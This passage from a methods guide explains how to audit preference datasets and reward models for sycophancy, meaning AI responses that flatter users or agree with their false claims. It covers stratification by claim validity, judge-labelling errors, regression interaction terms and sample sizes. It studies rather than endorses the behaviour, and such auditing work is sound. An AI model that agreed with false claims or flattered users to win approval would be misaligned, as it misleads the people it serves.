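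From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it barely changed, from 1.0 to 1.8. If someone pooled Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF in equal numbers at each level of stakes, the opposite changes would cancel, and they would find a gap of about 10 points at both levels and conclude that stakes made no difference.

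None of these results is a true reversal. The gap, like a win rate, is an average over pairs, so a dataset's aggregate can't have the opposite sign from all of its strata. A reversal could appear between the aggregates of two datasets, because their prompts differ. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims, while Chatbot Arena has more invalid ones and more users who seem closed to disagreement. The annotators' jobs also differed, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues think explains some of the contrast. Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values.

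The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF fairly well but Chatbot Arena less well, given the result for invalid moral claims. The preference also looks weaker when ties are included. The gap on the inappropriate-agreement flag was only +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment, but both responses had the same flag value in at least 80% of pairs. When exactly one response agreed inappropriately, it won about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A reward model learns about inappropriate agreement mainly from these pairs, so the preference in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena is modest but not negligible.

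Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for a good reason and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

### Correlations within and between prompts

Auditors often use correlations instead of win rates, for example to check whether sycophantic responses are just longer ones. A pooled correlation depends on differences between strata as well as within them, so it can have the opposite sign from the correlation inside every stratum.

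*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited sycophancy in eight versions of Google's Gemini. The prompts came from seven categories, including appeals to authority, requests for help with unethical acts, and "Egotistical Validation", in which users demand praise for their intellect or abilities. A judge model scored each response for sycophancy from 1 to 5. The audit contains no preference labels, but it shows how much the relationship between two features can vary across prompts.

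In a sample of 1,200 responses, the overall correlation between length and sycophancy was +0.178, but it varied by prompt category. It was +0.548 for appeals to authority, +0.510 for unethical proposals, and positive in four of the other five categories. In the fifth, Egotistical Validation (demands for praise), it was −0.163, and the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. An audit that adjusts for length with a single coefficient would therefore adjust too little for appeals to authority and in the wrong direction for demands for praise.

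The negative correlation is less certain than the two large positive ones. If the categories are about equally common in the sample, each has about 170 responses, which puts −0.163 only about two standard errors from zero. Responses to the same prompt also tend to resemble each other, and Keough estimates that the 8,830 responses in the full audit carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The judge's severity scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.23 on 73 responses), and most of the human raters were the author or members of his family.

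Each category also mixes responses written under three system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which could influence both length and flattery. The system prompts did affect another of Keough's comparisons. Averaged over all three, the share of Egotistical Validation prompts on which the model refused or corrected the user fell by about 10 percentage points between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Without protective instructions, it fell by about 29 points. The protective instructions had pushed both generations close to 100%, which left little room for a difference.

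The finest stratification treats each prompt as its own stratum. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) does this to re-examine a published method for removing length bias from reward models. The method fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the prediction from the reward. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, it reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. By this measure, which is the usual check, the method had nearly removed the bias.

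The correction did not remove the correlation between reward and answer length within prompts. After it, the four newest reward models all had negative within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval, meaning they tended to favour shorter answers to the same prompt. For three of them, the correlation was larger in absolute value than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models had positive correlations after the correction, four of them larger than before.

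A small example shows how a correction can do this. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2 to both responses to an essay prompt, which are 400 and 500 words long, and a score of 1 to both responses to a short question, which are 50 and 150 words long. Within each prompt, length doesn't affect the score, but the pooled correlation is strongly positive because the essays are longer and score higher. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by about 0.26 for every 100 words. Subtracting this trend brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it creates a preference for brevity within each prompt, where the longer response now scores about 0.26 less than the shorter one.

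On AlpacaEval, the pooled correlation was near zero even though the correlations within prompts were negative. Differences between prompts offset the negative correlations within them, and the same kind of offset causes a true reversal. The correlations on AlpacaEval and GSM8K have opposite signs for a separate reason, which is that the effect differs between kinds of task.

Preference data and reward models compare only responses to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts matters. Lamparth and colleagues confirmed that this correlation can affect accuracy. When they used the corrected rewards to choose the best of several answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one of the five models.

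### When to stratify

An auditor should stratify by prompt properties that could affect both the features of the responses and the labellers' choices. For sycophancy, the obvious property is whether the user's claim is correct. Other good candidates are the topic, the stakes, the user's openness to disagreement, the dataset and the instructions the labellers received.

The auditor then has to decide whether and how to combine the strata. Weighting both sets of pairs by the same mix of prompts prevents a reversal like the one in the worked example. If 10% of an assistant's conversations will involve false claims, weighting by that mix gives confident agreement a win rate of 80.5% and hedged agreement 75%. These numbers help predict what training will reward overall, but they are a poor measure of sycophancy because 90% of the weight is on true claims. The auditor should therefore always report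 the result for false claims separately.

Stratifying by something the response influenced can hide the response's effect. Suppose an auditor asks labellers whether they believed the user's false claim after reading the two responses, and sorts the pairs by the answer. Confident agreement leaves 60% of labellers believing the claim, and hedged agreement leaves 30%. Whether confident or hedged, agreement wins 80% of the time among labellers who believe the claim and 20% among those who don't. Overall, confident agreement wins 56% of the time and hedged agreement 38%, but within each group of labellers the two win equally often.

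Here the pooled comparison is right. Confidence raises the win rate by 18 points because it makes people believe something false, so sorting by belief removes the effect that the auditor wanted to measure. Sorting by the user's next message, or by the reasons that labellers give for their choice, causes the same problem. Sorting by claim validity avoids it as long as the person or model that assigns the validity label looks only at the prompt. A grader that has read a persuasive response might let it influence the label.

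Stratifying by prompt properties also can't remove differences between people that those properties don't capture. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this problem when users judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask more specialized questions, receive answers full of jargon, and are more likely to enjoy jargon. The data would suggest that specialized questions should get technical answers, but other people who asked the same questions might disagree.

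Chatbot Arena voters usually judge answers to their own prompts, so people who write defensive prompts may also generally vote for validation. The larger gap among users who seemed closed to disagreement (+21.8 against +13.4 for valid claims) could therefore come from the wording of the prompts, the people who wrote them, or both. Giving the same prompts to randomly chosen labellers would separate the two explanations.

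### When a prompt type and a feature never occur apart

Stratifying works only if each stratum contains the comparison of interest. Suppose all the confident pairs in the worked example concerned false claims and had a win rate of 40%, while all the hedged pairs concerned true claims and had a win rate of 80%. Confidence might have lowered the win rate by 40 points, or false claims might have lowered it by 50 while confidence raised it by 10. The auditor couldn't tell which explanation was right, however many such pairs the data contained.

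Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a failure of positivity, also called overlap, the condition that every combination of the relevant properties has some chance of occurring. They also argue that the prompt rarely has an additive effect on rewards, since a summary, for instance, should be more concise than a short story. If a feature's effect depends on the type of prompt, results from one type cannot safely be used to estimate combinations missing from another. A regression may still produce an estimate for the missing combination, but that estimate comes from the model's assumptions.

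They tested the consequences on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and a different set, designed to provoke harmful answers, for harmlessness. The original data therefore has no harmlessness labels for the first set and no helpfulness labels for the second. They added synthetic labels for these missing combinations, trained three kinds of reward model on only the original combinations, and tested them on the missing ones. All three did well on the combinations they were trained on, but their accuracy on the others was just under 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more of the missing combinations.

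A strong correlation can cause a similar problem even when every combination is present. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made the labels depend on how truthful a response was and how well it followed instructions, and varied the correlation between these two features. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs in which the two features were negatively correlated fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who checked only held-out data like the training data would therefore have missed the problem. The natural correlation in UltraFeedback, the dataset they used, is 0.63.

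Before testing anything, an auditor should count the pairs for every combination of prompt type and response feature. Where a count is zero or close to it, the auditor should report that the effect cannot be estimated there from the data, and should not merge that stratum with a fuller one. Changes to the design of the reward model helped in the HH-RLHF experiment, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in which the researcher controls the features. To test confident agreement, a researcher would obtain confident and hedged versions of both agreement and correction, for both true and false claims, and assign them to labellers at random. About 400 pairs with confident agreement and 400 with hedged agreement, all on false claims, would be enough to put the 10-point difference in the worked example three standard errors from zero.

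## Labelling responses and choosing which combinations to test

The prompts and responses need labels before an auditor can sort pairs by stratum and feature. A language model usually assigns these labels, and people check a sample. Labelling mistakes matter more here than in a single-feature audit, because mistakes that are more common in one kind of response can look like an interaction. The auditor should therefore check the labels before looking at which responses the preference labellers chose.

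### Labelling one property at a time

The auditor first defines each feature in a way that distinguishes it from similar ones. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects sycophancy, tells its judge that empathy alone is not sycophancy unless the response also validates the user's framing or conclusion. Without such a rule, a judge might count every kind reply as agreement, and the auditor could not measure the effect of kindness in responses that disagree. With the rule, GPT-4 matched manual labels 86.4% of the time after the researchers excluded unclear cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

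*What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on labelling text for social science, points out that an expert who applied an incomplete definition perfectly would still produce wrong labels, and that later statistical correction would not remove the bias. A definition of agreement therefore has to cover responses that accept part of a claim or repeat the user's premise without comment. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), two trained students used a four-way scale of affirmation and gave the same label only 49% of the time (kappa 0.31), mostly because they disagreed about whether a response was implicitly affirming or neutral. They agreed 84% of the time (kappa 0.67) on the simpler distinction between explicit affirmation and none. An auditor can make implicit agreement a separate category and run each test with and without it.

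The judge should then see the prompt and one response, without the rival response or the labellers' choice, and answer one question about it. Labels such as "more confident than the other", like those in Sharma and colleagues' audit, discard information that a product term needs. Asking about several features at once encourages a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo in essay grading as the correlation left between a judge's sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity. When six cheaper models scored each aspect of an essay in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. This was an exploratory test, and one of the six models did not improve. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls in its main runs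 because of halo, and the only real drawback is the larger number of calls.

The auditor should also use one version of the judge throughout. Sunkavalli found that replacing one model with its successor moved average scores by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. If different versions labelled HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a difference between the datasets might come from the change of version.

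The judge should label claim validity in a separate pass, seeing only the prompt and any reference material. Otherwise, a response that agrees persuasively could lead the judge to mark a false claim as true, which would remove a case the audit is looking for from the false-claim stratum. The auditor can test for this by relabelling a few hundred prompts with a response attached and checking whether confident agreement makes the judge mark more claims as correct. Hiding the responses doesn't help with false claims that the judge already believes. Labellers probably believe many of the same claims, so the auditor should have someone check a sample of the claims marked correct against outside sources.

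### Measuring label errors

Next, people label a sample of the same responses so that the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates separately for each feature, because agreement between people and models can differ between features. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and model ratings of the same 300 responses was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the trait much closer to what a sycophancy audit measures.

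False positive and false negative rates should also be measured separately. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that accepted 10.4% of the elements missing from an answer but rejected 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

For combinations, the auditor also has to measure the judge's error rate in labelling one feature at each value of the other. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a judge with 95% accuracy can bias a regression by any amount if its errors depend on the variables under study. For example, suppose all the prompts contain false claims, a quarter of the responses agree with the claim, and the rest correct it. The judge labels hesitant responses perfectly but labels 20% of confident corrections as agreement. Out of 100 confident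 responses, it labels 40 as agreeing, though only 25 do.

If agreement lowers the reward by 0.6 at either level of confidence, its apparent effect among confident responses is only 25/40 as large, or −0.375. The second row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show four more.

| Labellers' preference | Judge's errors | Measured effect, hesitant | Measured effect, confident | Apparent interaction |
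|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize all agreement equally | None | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Penalize all agreement equally | 20% of confident corrections | −0.6 | −0.375 | +0.225 |
| Penalize all agreement equally | 20% of all corrections | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Reward confident agreement more | None | +0.6 | +0.96 | +0.36 |
| Reward confident agreement more | 20% of confident corrections | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

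In the second row, the auditor would wrongly conclude that confidence makes labellers more tolerant of agreement with false claims. In the last row, the same judge's errors hide a real interaction. Errors that are equally common at both levels of confidence make every effect look smaller, but don't create an interaction. If a quarter of the responses are confident, the judge in the second row is right about 96% of the time, so the auditor wouldn't notice the problem from its overall accuracy.

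The auditor can detect the fault by comparing error rates for confident and hesitant corrections in the human-labelled sample. With 100 of each, a gap between 20% and 5% would be about three standard errors. A random sample of 300 responses would contain only about 56 confident corrections, so the auditor should oversample the rare combinations.

Another check is to run the same regression with both sets of labels, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) does to find coefficients with the wrong sign or size. With a few hundred human labels, the estimate of an interaction will usually be too imprecise for this check to help, so the error rates are more informative.

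Repeating the judge's scoring, or adding more judges, is a poor substitute for human labels. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as two independent models would have. On 5.1% of items, all nine were wrong, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

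For the same reason, people should also check cases where judges agree. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, human reviewers examined all 530 cases where two judges disagreed and 100 random cases where they agreed. Both judges had missed sycophancy in 10 of those 100.

### Checking that features can be told apart

Two features may be impossible to separate because they nearly always occur together in the responses or because the judge confuses them. In both cases, their scores are highly correlated. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in many scores, to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Its results imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the scores for correctness and style. Perhaps the correct answers were also better written. Whatever the cause, an auditor with only these scores would struggle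 to tell which quality labellers preferred.

A useful test is to vary one property and see which scores follow it. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had a model answer 25 prompts neutrally, then rewrite each answer in three steps towards sycophancy and three steps away from it. A judge scored all 175 responses on seven attributes from 0 to 4. These are the averages for five of them, where 0 is the neutral answer and +3 the most sycophantic:

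| Level | Overt flattery | Positive sentiment | Politeness | Belief conformity | Failure to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| +1 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| +2 | 4.00 | 3.68 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| +3 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

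Politeness and flattery are different features here. Flattery reaches the top of the scale after one step and stays there, while politeness peaks in the neutral answers and then falls almost to zero. The correlation between the two scores is only about 0.1, even though the judge scored all seven attributes in one call. Belief conformity also falls as the responses become more extreme, so an auditor shouldn't use flattery as a stand-in for agreement.

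Flattery and positive sentiment have a correlation of 0.99 across the seven levels, so these averages can't separate their effects. Failure to correct barely varies, perhaps because the prompts mostly ask for opinions and contain few errors to correct. The result for politeness depends on how it is measured. Bohacek and colleagues also counted polite words, and the most sycophantic answers contained them about as often as the neutral ones did. The judge apparently didn't rate grovelling as polite, so an auditor who used a word list would be testing a different feature from the one the judge scored.

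These answers were deliberately exaggerated. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied more ordinary answers, from an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed economic choices with a chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chatbot's agreement and flattery separately on scales from 1 to 9, and research assistants rated 160 of the conversations.

| Correlation between ratings | Agreement | Flattery |
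|---|---|---|
| Person and Claude | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Human ratings are noisy, so a low correlation with one person's ratings doesn't prove that the judge is poor. An auditor should have several people rate each response and compare the judge with their average. In ordinary chats, the human ratings of agreement averaged 5.8, while Claude's averaged 7.5. A constant difference would cancel when comparing two responses, but it would matter if the auditor counted every score above 5 as agreement.

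Conlon and Schwardmann then used both ratings to predict participants' decisions. In ordinary chats, people's final choices tended to be closer to their initial leaning when the chatbot agreed more. Flattery had little association with this closeness in a regression that also included agreement and the balance of arguments, but it did have one when the chatbot had been instructed to be more sycophantic. Two ratings of the same thing would be unlikely to give such different results, which suggests that agreement and flattery are separate features, though it doesn't show that either caused the decisions.

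When a regression can't separate two features, one estimated effect tends to rise as the other falls. Sharma and colleagues found that the estimates for explicit and implicit agreement had the strongest negative correlation of any pair, and warned that the individual effects might be unreliable. An auditor asking whether labellers reward agreement would lose little by merging these two features. Merging agreement with confidence would make the audit pointless, so if the regression can't separate those two, the auditor needs responses that have one without the other.

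### Counting comparisons

A pair provides no information about a combination if both responses have it, or if neither does and they are otherwise alike. So the auditor has to count comparisons as well as responses. In the worked example with no overall preference for agreement or confidence, 15,000 random pairs would divide roughly as follows. The last column assumes that one prompt in ten contains a false claim, and "correction" means any response that doesn't agree.

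| Comparison | All pairs | Pairs with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant agreement and hesitant correction | 3,164 | 316 |
| Confident correction and hesitant correction | 3,164 | 316 |
| Confident agreement and hesitant correction | 1,055 | 105 |
| Hesitant agreement and confident correction | 1,055 | 105 |
| Confident agreement and hesitant agreement | 352 | 35 |
| Confident agreement and confident correction | 352 | 35 |
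| Two responses of the same kind | 5,859 | 586 |

About 39% of the pairs compare two responses of the same kind. Only 35 pairs provide the most direct test of whether labellers prefer confident agreement with a false claim to an equally confident correction, so the win rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Adding a third feature would leave fewer pairs for each comparison, because three yes-or-no features define eight kinds of response and 28 comparisons between them, or 112 if the auditor also separates four categories of claim validity.

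Even a large dataset may lack the comparisons needed to detect an interaction. Suppose half the pairs compare confident agreement with hesitant correction, and the other half compare hesitant agreement with confident correction. Confident agreement wins 64.6% of the first type, and the second type splits evenly. These results fit the worked example, in which each feature alone lowers the reward by 0.3 and the interaction is 1.2. They fit equally well if each feature raises the reward by 0.3 and there is no interaction. Collecting more pairs of the same two types would not distinguish these explanations. The auditor needs pairs that differ in one feature at a time, such as agreement against correction when both are confident and again when both are hesitant.

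If the auditor skips this count, a sparse cell will show up later as an interaction estimate with a very wide confidence interval, or one that changes sign when a few pairs are removed.

### Choosing combinations in advance

The 23 features in the HH-RLHF audit form 1,771 triples as well as 253 pairs. If none of them had any real interaction, testing them all at the usual 5% level would still flag about 13 pairs and 89 triples. Statistical corrections reduce the number of false alarms but make real effects harder to detect, so the auditor should begin with a short list of combinations and a reason for each. For a sycophancy audit, it might include these:

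| Combination | Why it might affect labellers' choices |
|---|---|
| Confident agreement with a false claim | Certainty may discourage them from checking |
| Long agreement with a contested claim | Length may look like evidence of careful work |
| Reassurance that accepts the user's framing | Comfort may make the lack of criticism less noticeable |
| Blunt correction of a false claim | They may accept correction only when it is polite |

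Labellers might penalize the last combination. It belongs on the list because a model that learns to avoid blunt corrections might avoid corrections altogether. For each entry, the auditor should also write down the expected direction of the effect, the smallest effect worth acting on and the comparisons needed to measure it.

A model's explanations of labellers' choices may not help predict those choices. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, tested such explanations in its HUMAINE project, where people talk to two anonymous chatbots and choose between them. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, measured features of a conversation could predict the choice about 66% of the time. To improve on this, the researchers had a model explain choices it had seen and turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response committed to a recommendation. They then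 scored these features again without revealing the choices. Adding the blind scores made predictions 1.4 percentage points less accurate.

Prolific concludes that the explanations were rationalizations, which may be too strong for some of the features. In a separate analysis, a measure similar to one of them, whether a response was personalized to the user, did predict which response won. The features may not have helped because the predictor already had much of the same information. Still, the explanations had sounded convincing, and only blind scoring showed that they didn't help. If a feature predicts choices well only when the judge can see them, the judge was probably using the choice to assign the label.

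Searching for combinations is still worthwhile, because a list written in advance will miss combinations nobody expected. The auditor should set aside part of the data before starting, search the rest, and then test each promising combination once on the part set aside. Pairs that share a prompt should go in the same part, or the test would partly repeat the search. A chance finding will usually shrink or disappear in the new data. Rare combinations may have too few pairs for this. If a third of the data were set aside, only about 12 of the 35 comparisons between confident agreement and confident correction on false claims would be available for the final test, so the auditor would have to collect more.

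## Regression models that test for interactions

Once the responses have labels, the auditor can fit a single logistic regression to all the pairs. The regression can estimate an interaction and its standard error while adjusting for length and other features. However, the most obvious way to build the product term is wrong.

### Building the product term

The starting point is again the reward r = aA + cC + dAC, where A marks agreement and C marks confidence. Let A₁ and C₁ describe the first response in a pair, and A₂ and C₂ the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response equal its reward minus the other's:

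$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a(A_1 - A_2) + c(C_1 - C_2) + d(A_1C_1 - A_2C_2)$$

The auditor therefore multiplies agreement by confidence within each response and then subtracts. It is tempting to subtract first and multiply the two differences, but this gives a different column of numbers:

| First response | Second response | A₁ − A₂ | C₁ − C₂ | Difference of products | Product of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
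| Confident agreement | Hesitant agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Confident correction | Hesitant correction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident agreement | Hesitant correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hesitant correction | Confident agreement | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last two rows show the same pair in opposite orders. Swapping the responses must reverse the sign of the log-odds, so every term in the regression has to change sign. The difference of products changes sign, but the product of differences is 1 in both rows. If the order of responses is random, the coefficient on the product of differences will be close to zero even when labellers strongly reward the combination. If the data file always lists the chosen response first, that coefficient will mostly reflect how common each type of comparison is.

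Comparative labels, such as "more confident than the other", don't give enough information to compute this term. The pairs in the top two rows would both get the codes 0 and 1, but their differences of products are not the same.

The same rule applies in conjoint experiments, surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes are randomly assigned. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, require each effect in the left-hand profile to be equal and opposite to the corresponding effect in the right-hand one. They also separate interactions within a profile from interactions between profiles. In preference data, an interaction between responses would mean that the effect of agreement in one response depends on whether the other response is confident. The regression term for this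 interaction is A₁C₂ − A₂C₁, which also changes sign when the responses swap places.

The Bradley-Terry model has no such term, because it gives each response a reward that does not depend on the response it is compared with. A standard reward model scores one response at a time, so it can't learn this effect either. The auditor should still add the term once as a check. A large coefficient would mean that labellers' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, and that the estimate of d may be misleading.

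### Adding claim validity

Let F be 1 if the user's claim is false and 0 if it is correct. F has the same value for both responses, so it cancels unless it multiplies a response feature. Writing ΔA for A₁ − A₂, ΔC for C₁ − C₂ and Δ(AC) for the difference of products, the full model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (a + a_F F)\,\Delta A + (c + c_F F)\,\Delta C + (d + d_F F)\,\Delta(AC)$$

This table gives invented values for the six coefficients and explains what each one measures:

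| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | +0.8 | Effect of agreeing with a correct claim, in hesitant responses |
| c | +0.2 | Effect of confidence in responses that dispute a correct claim |
| d | 0 | How much confidence changes the effect of agreeing with a correct claim |
| a_F | −1.4 | How much a changes when the claim is false |
| c_F | −0.1 | How much c changes when the claim is false |
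| d_F | +0.7 | How much d changes when the claim is false |

The main question in a sycophancy audit is whether labellers prefer agreement with a false claim to an equally confident correction, and answering it requires a sum of coefficients. For hesitant responses, the sum is a + a_F = −0.6, a win rate of 35% for agreement. For confident responses, it is a + a_F + d + d_F = +0.1, or about 52%. These labellers usually reject agreement with a false claim when both responses are hesitant, but are almost indifferent when both are confident. Someone who read a alone as "the effect of agreement" and d alone as "the interaction" would instead report that labellers like agreement and that confidence does not change this preference.

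Because every coefficient can change with F, the model gives the same estimates as separate regressions on the two strata. It also gives a standard error for d_F, which the auditor needs because finding a significant interaction for false claims but not for correct ones does not show that the two interactions differ. For contested claims and claims that can't be checked, the auditor adds an indicator for each category in the same way as F.

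### Fitting the worked example

In the earlier example where neither feature is preferred overall, an additive regression on 15,000 random pairs would give coefficients of about −0.005 for both agreement and confidence. Adding the product term would recover coefficients of −0.3 for agreement, −0.3 for confidence and 1.2 for their interaction. The standard errors would be about 0.03 for each feature and 0.065 for the interaction, so the interaction would be more than 18 standard errors from zero.

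The regression also uses indirect comparisons. If one prompt in ten contains a false claim, only 35 of the 15,000 pairs directly compare confident agreement with a false claim to an equally confident correction. But many other pairs compare one of these two responses with a hesitant correction, and the difference between the effects in those two types of pairs estimates the effect the auditor wants to measure. When the regression combines all the pairs with false claims, the standard error of the win rate falls from about 8 percentage points to about 4. This works only if rewards are consistent from one type of comparison to another, which is another reason to check for interactions between responses.

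The coefficients on agreement and confidence depend on how the features are coded, because each measures one feature's effect when the other is zero. If C is 0 for hesitant responses, the coefficient on agreement, −0.3, is its effect in those responses. If the auditor centres both features by subtracting their averages (0.25 for each) before multiplying them, the coefficients on agreement, confidence and their product become 0, 0 and 1.2, but the predictions stay the same. The coefficient on agreement is now its average effect. Centring helps when confidence is scored from 1 to 7, because no response has a confidence of zero. Anyone comparing two audits needs to know which coding each one used.

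### Log-odds and percentages

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose agreement alone gives a response an 80% win rate, or odds of 4 to 1, against an otherwise similar one, and confidence alone does the same. If the effects add in log-odds, the odds multiply, so a response with both features has odds of 16 to 1 and wins 94% of the time. On the percentage scale, each feature alone adds 30 points to a starting rate of 50%, so adding both gains would give an impossible 110%.

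*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the corresponding formulas for two treatments. On the percentage scale, the interaction is the rate with both, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither, which here is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16 points. On the odds scale, it is the odds ratio for both divided by the product of the separate odds ratios, or 16/(4 × 4) = 1, which means no interaction. An auditor would conclude that agreement and confidence weaken each other's effects when working in percentages, but that they act independently when working in log-odds.

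The two scales can even give the interaction opposite signs. If the combination won 95% of the time, the interaction would be −15 percentage points but +0.17 in log-odds. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, warns that the direction of an interaction can change with the scale, except where an effect is positive in one group and negative in the other. The worked example is an exception of this kind, because agreement lowers the reward for hesitant responses and raises it for confident ones. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, which studies why repeated statements seem truer, points out that a nonlinear transformation can remove some other interactions entirely.

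Log-odds are the better scale for estimation, because a Bradley-Terry reward model learns its rewards on that scale. Readers will find win rates easier to interpret, so the auditor should also report the predicted win rate for each combination, with a confidence interval. For the invented coefficients above, these are the win rates against a hesitant response that disagrees with the user:

| Response | Correct claim | False claim |
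|---|---|---|
| Hesitant agreement | 69% | 35% |
| Confident disagreement | 55% | 52% |
| Confident agreement | 73% | 55% |

The table shows that confident agreement with a false claim beats a hesitant correction more than half the time, which is hard to see in the six coefficients.

### Why a coefficient can change without confounding

Auditors often add a feature to a regression to see whether the coefficient on agreement changes. A change suggests confounding in a linear regression, but in a logistic regression the coefficient can change even if the new feature has no association with agreement.

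Suppose that agreement adds 0.6 to a response's log-odds of winning, and that one response in each pair is also better written, which adds 2. The agreeing response is the better-written one in half the pairs. It wins 93.1% of those pairs and 19.8% of the others, for an average of 56.4%. The log-odds of 56.4% are about 0.26, so a regression that omits writing quality gives agreement a coefficient of 0.26, and a regression that includes it gives 0.6. Both are correct, but 0.6 describes pairs with a given difference in writing quality, while 0.26 describes all the pairs together.

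Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives a more extreme case, in which a randomized treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 for every type of patient but by only about 1.6 in the pooled data. This happens because the same shift in log-odds changes the probability less for patients whose outcome is already nearly certain. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem. In the writing example, averaging either regression's predictions over the same pairs gives agreement a 56.4% win rate.

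In *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021) criticize a common rule that treats a 10% change in a coefficient as a sign of confounding. In their simulations, the change could overstate or understate the true confounding. They recommend choosing the features to adjust for in advance, based on subject knowledge. Auditors should also avoid comparing raw coefficients from regressions with different features, such as one audit that adjusts for 23 features and another that adjusts only for length.

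Random labelling errors shrink coefficients in a similar way. If labellers pick at random in 20% of pairs with false claims, perhaps because the topics are hard, an effect of 0.6 in those pairs will appear as about 0.47. The regression would then estimate a_F at −0.13, although the labellers' preferences have not changed. If all the coefficients are smaller for false claims by roughly the same proportion, noise is a more likely explanation than a difference in preferences.

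### How many pairs an interaction needs

A win rate near 50%, measured on n independent pairs, has a standard error of 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs the true effect to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an agreeing response that wins 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split, this gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{0.10}\right)^2 = 196$$

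An interaction is a difference between two win rates, such as agreement's win rate when both responses are confident and its win rate when both are hesitant. If each rate comes from half the pairs, the difference has a standard error of 1/√n, so detecting a 10-point difference requires (2.8/0.10)² = 784 pairs. Testing whether that difference is larger for false claims than for correct ones involves four win rates, which doubles the standard error.

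| What the auditor tests | Size of effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether agreement wins more than half the time | 10 points | 196 |
| Whether its win rate depends on confidence | 10 points | 784 |
| Whether its win rate depends on confidence | 5 points | 3,136 |
| Whether that dependence differs between false and correct claims | 10 points | 3,136 |
| Whether that dependence differs between false and correct claims | 5 points | 12,544 |

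Detecting an interaction takes four times as many pairs as detecting an average effect of the same size, and halving the effect quadruples the number again. An interaction half as large as a 10-point average effect therefore requires 16 times as many pairs, 3,136 instead of 196. An audit with just enough data to detect average effects will miss most interactions of a realistic size, so a non-significant product term is weak evidence that there is no interaction.

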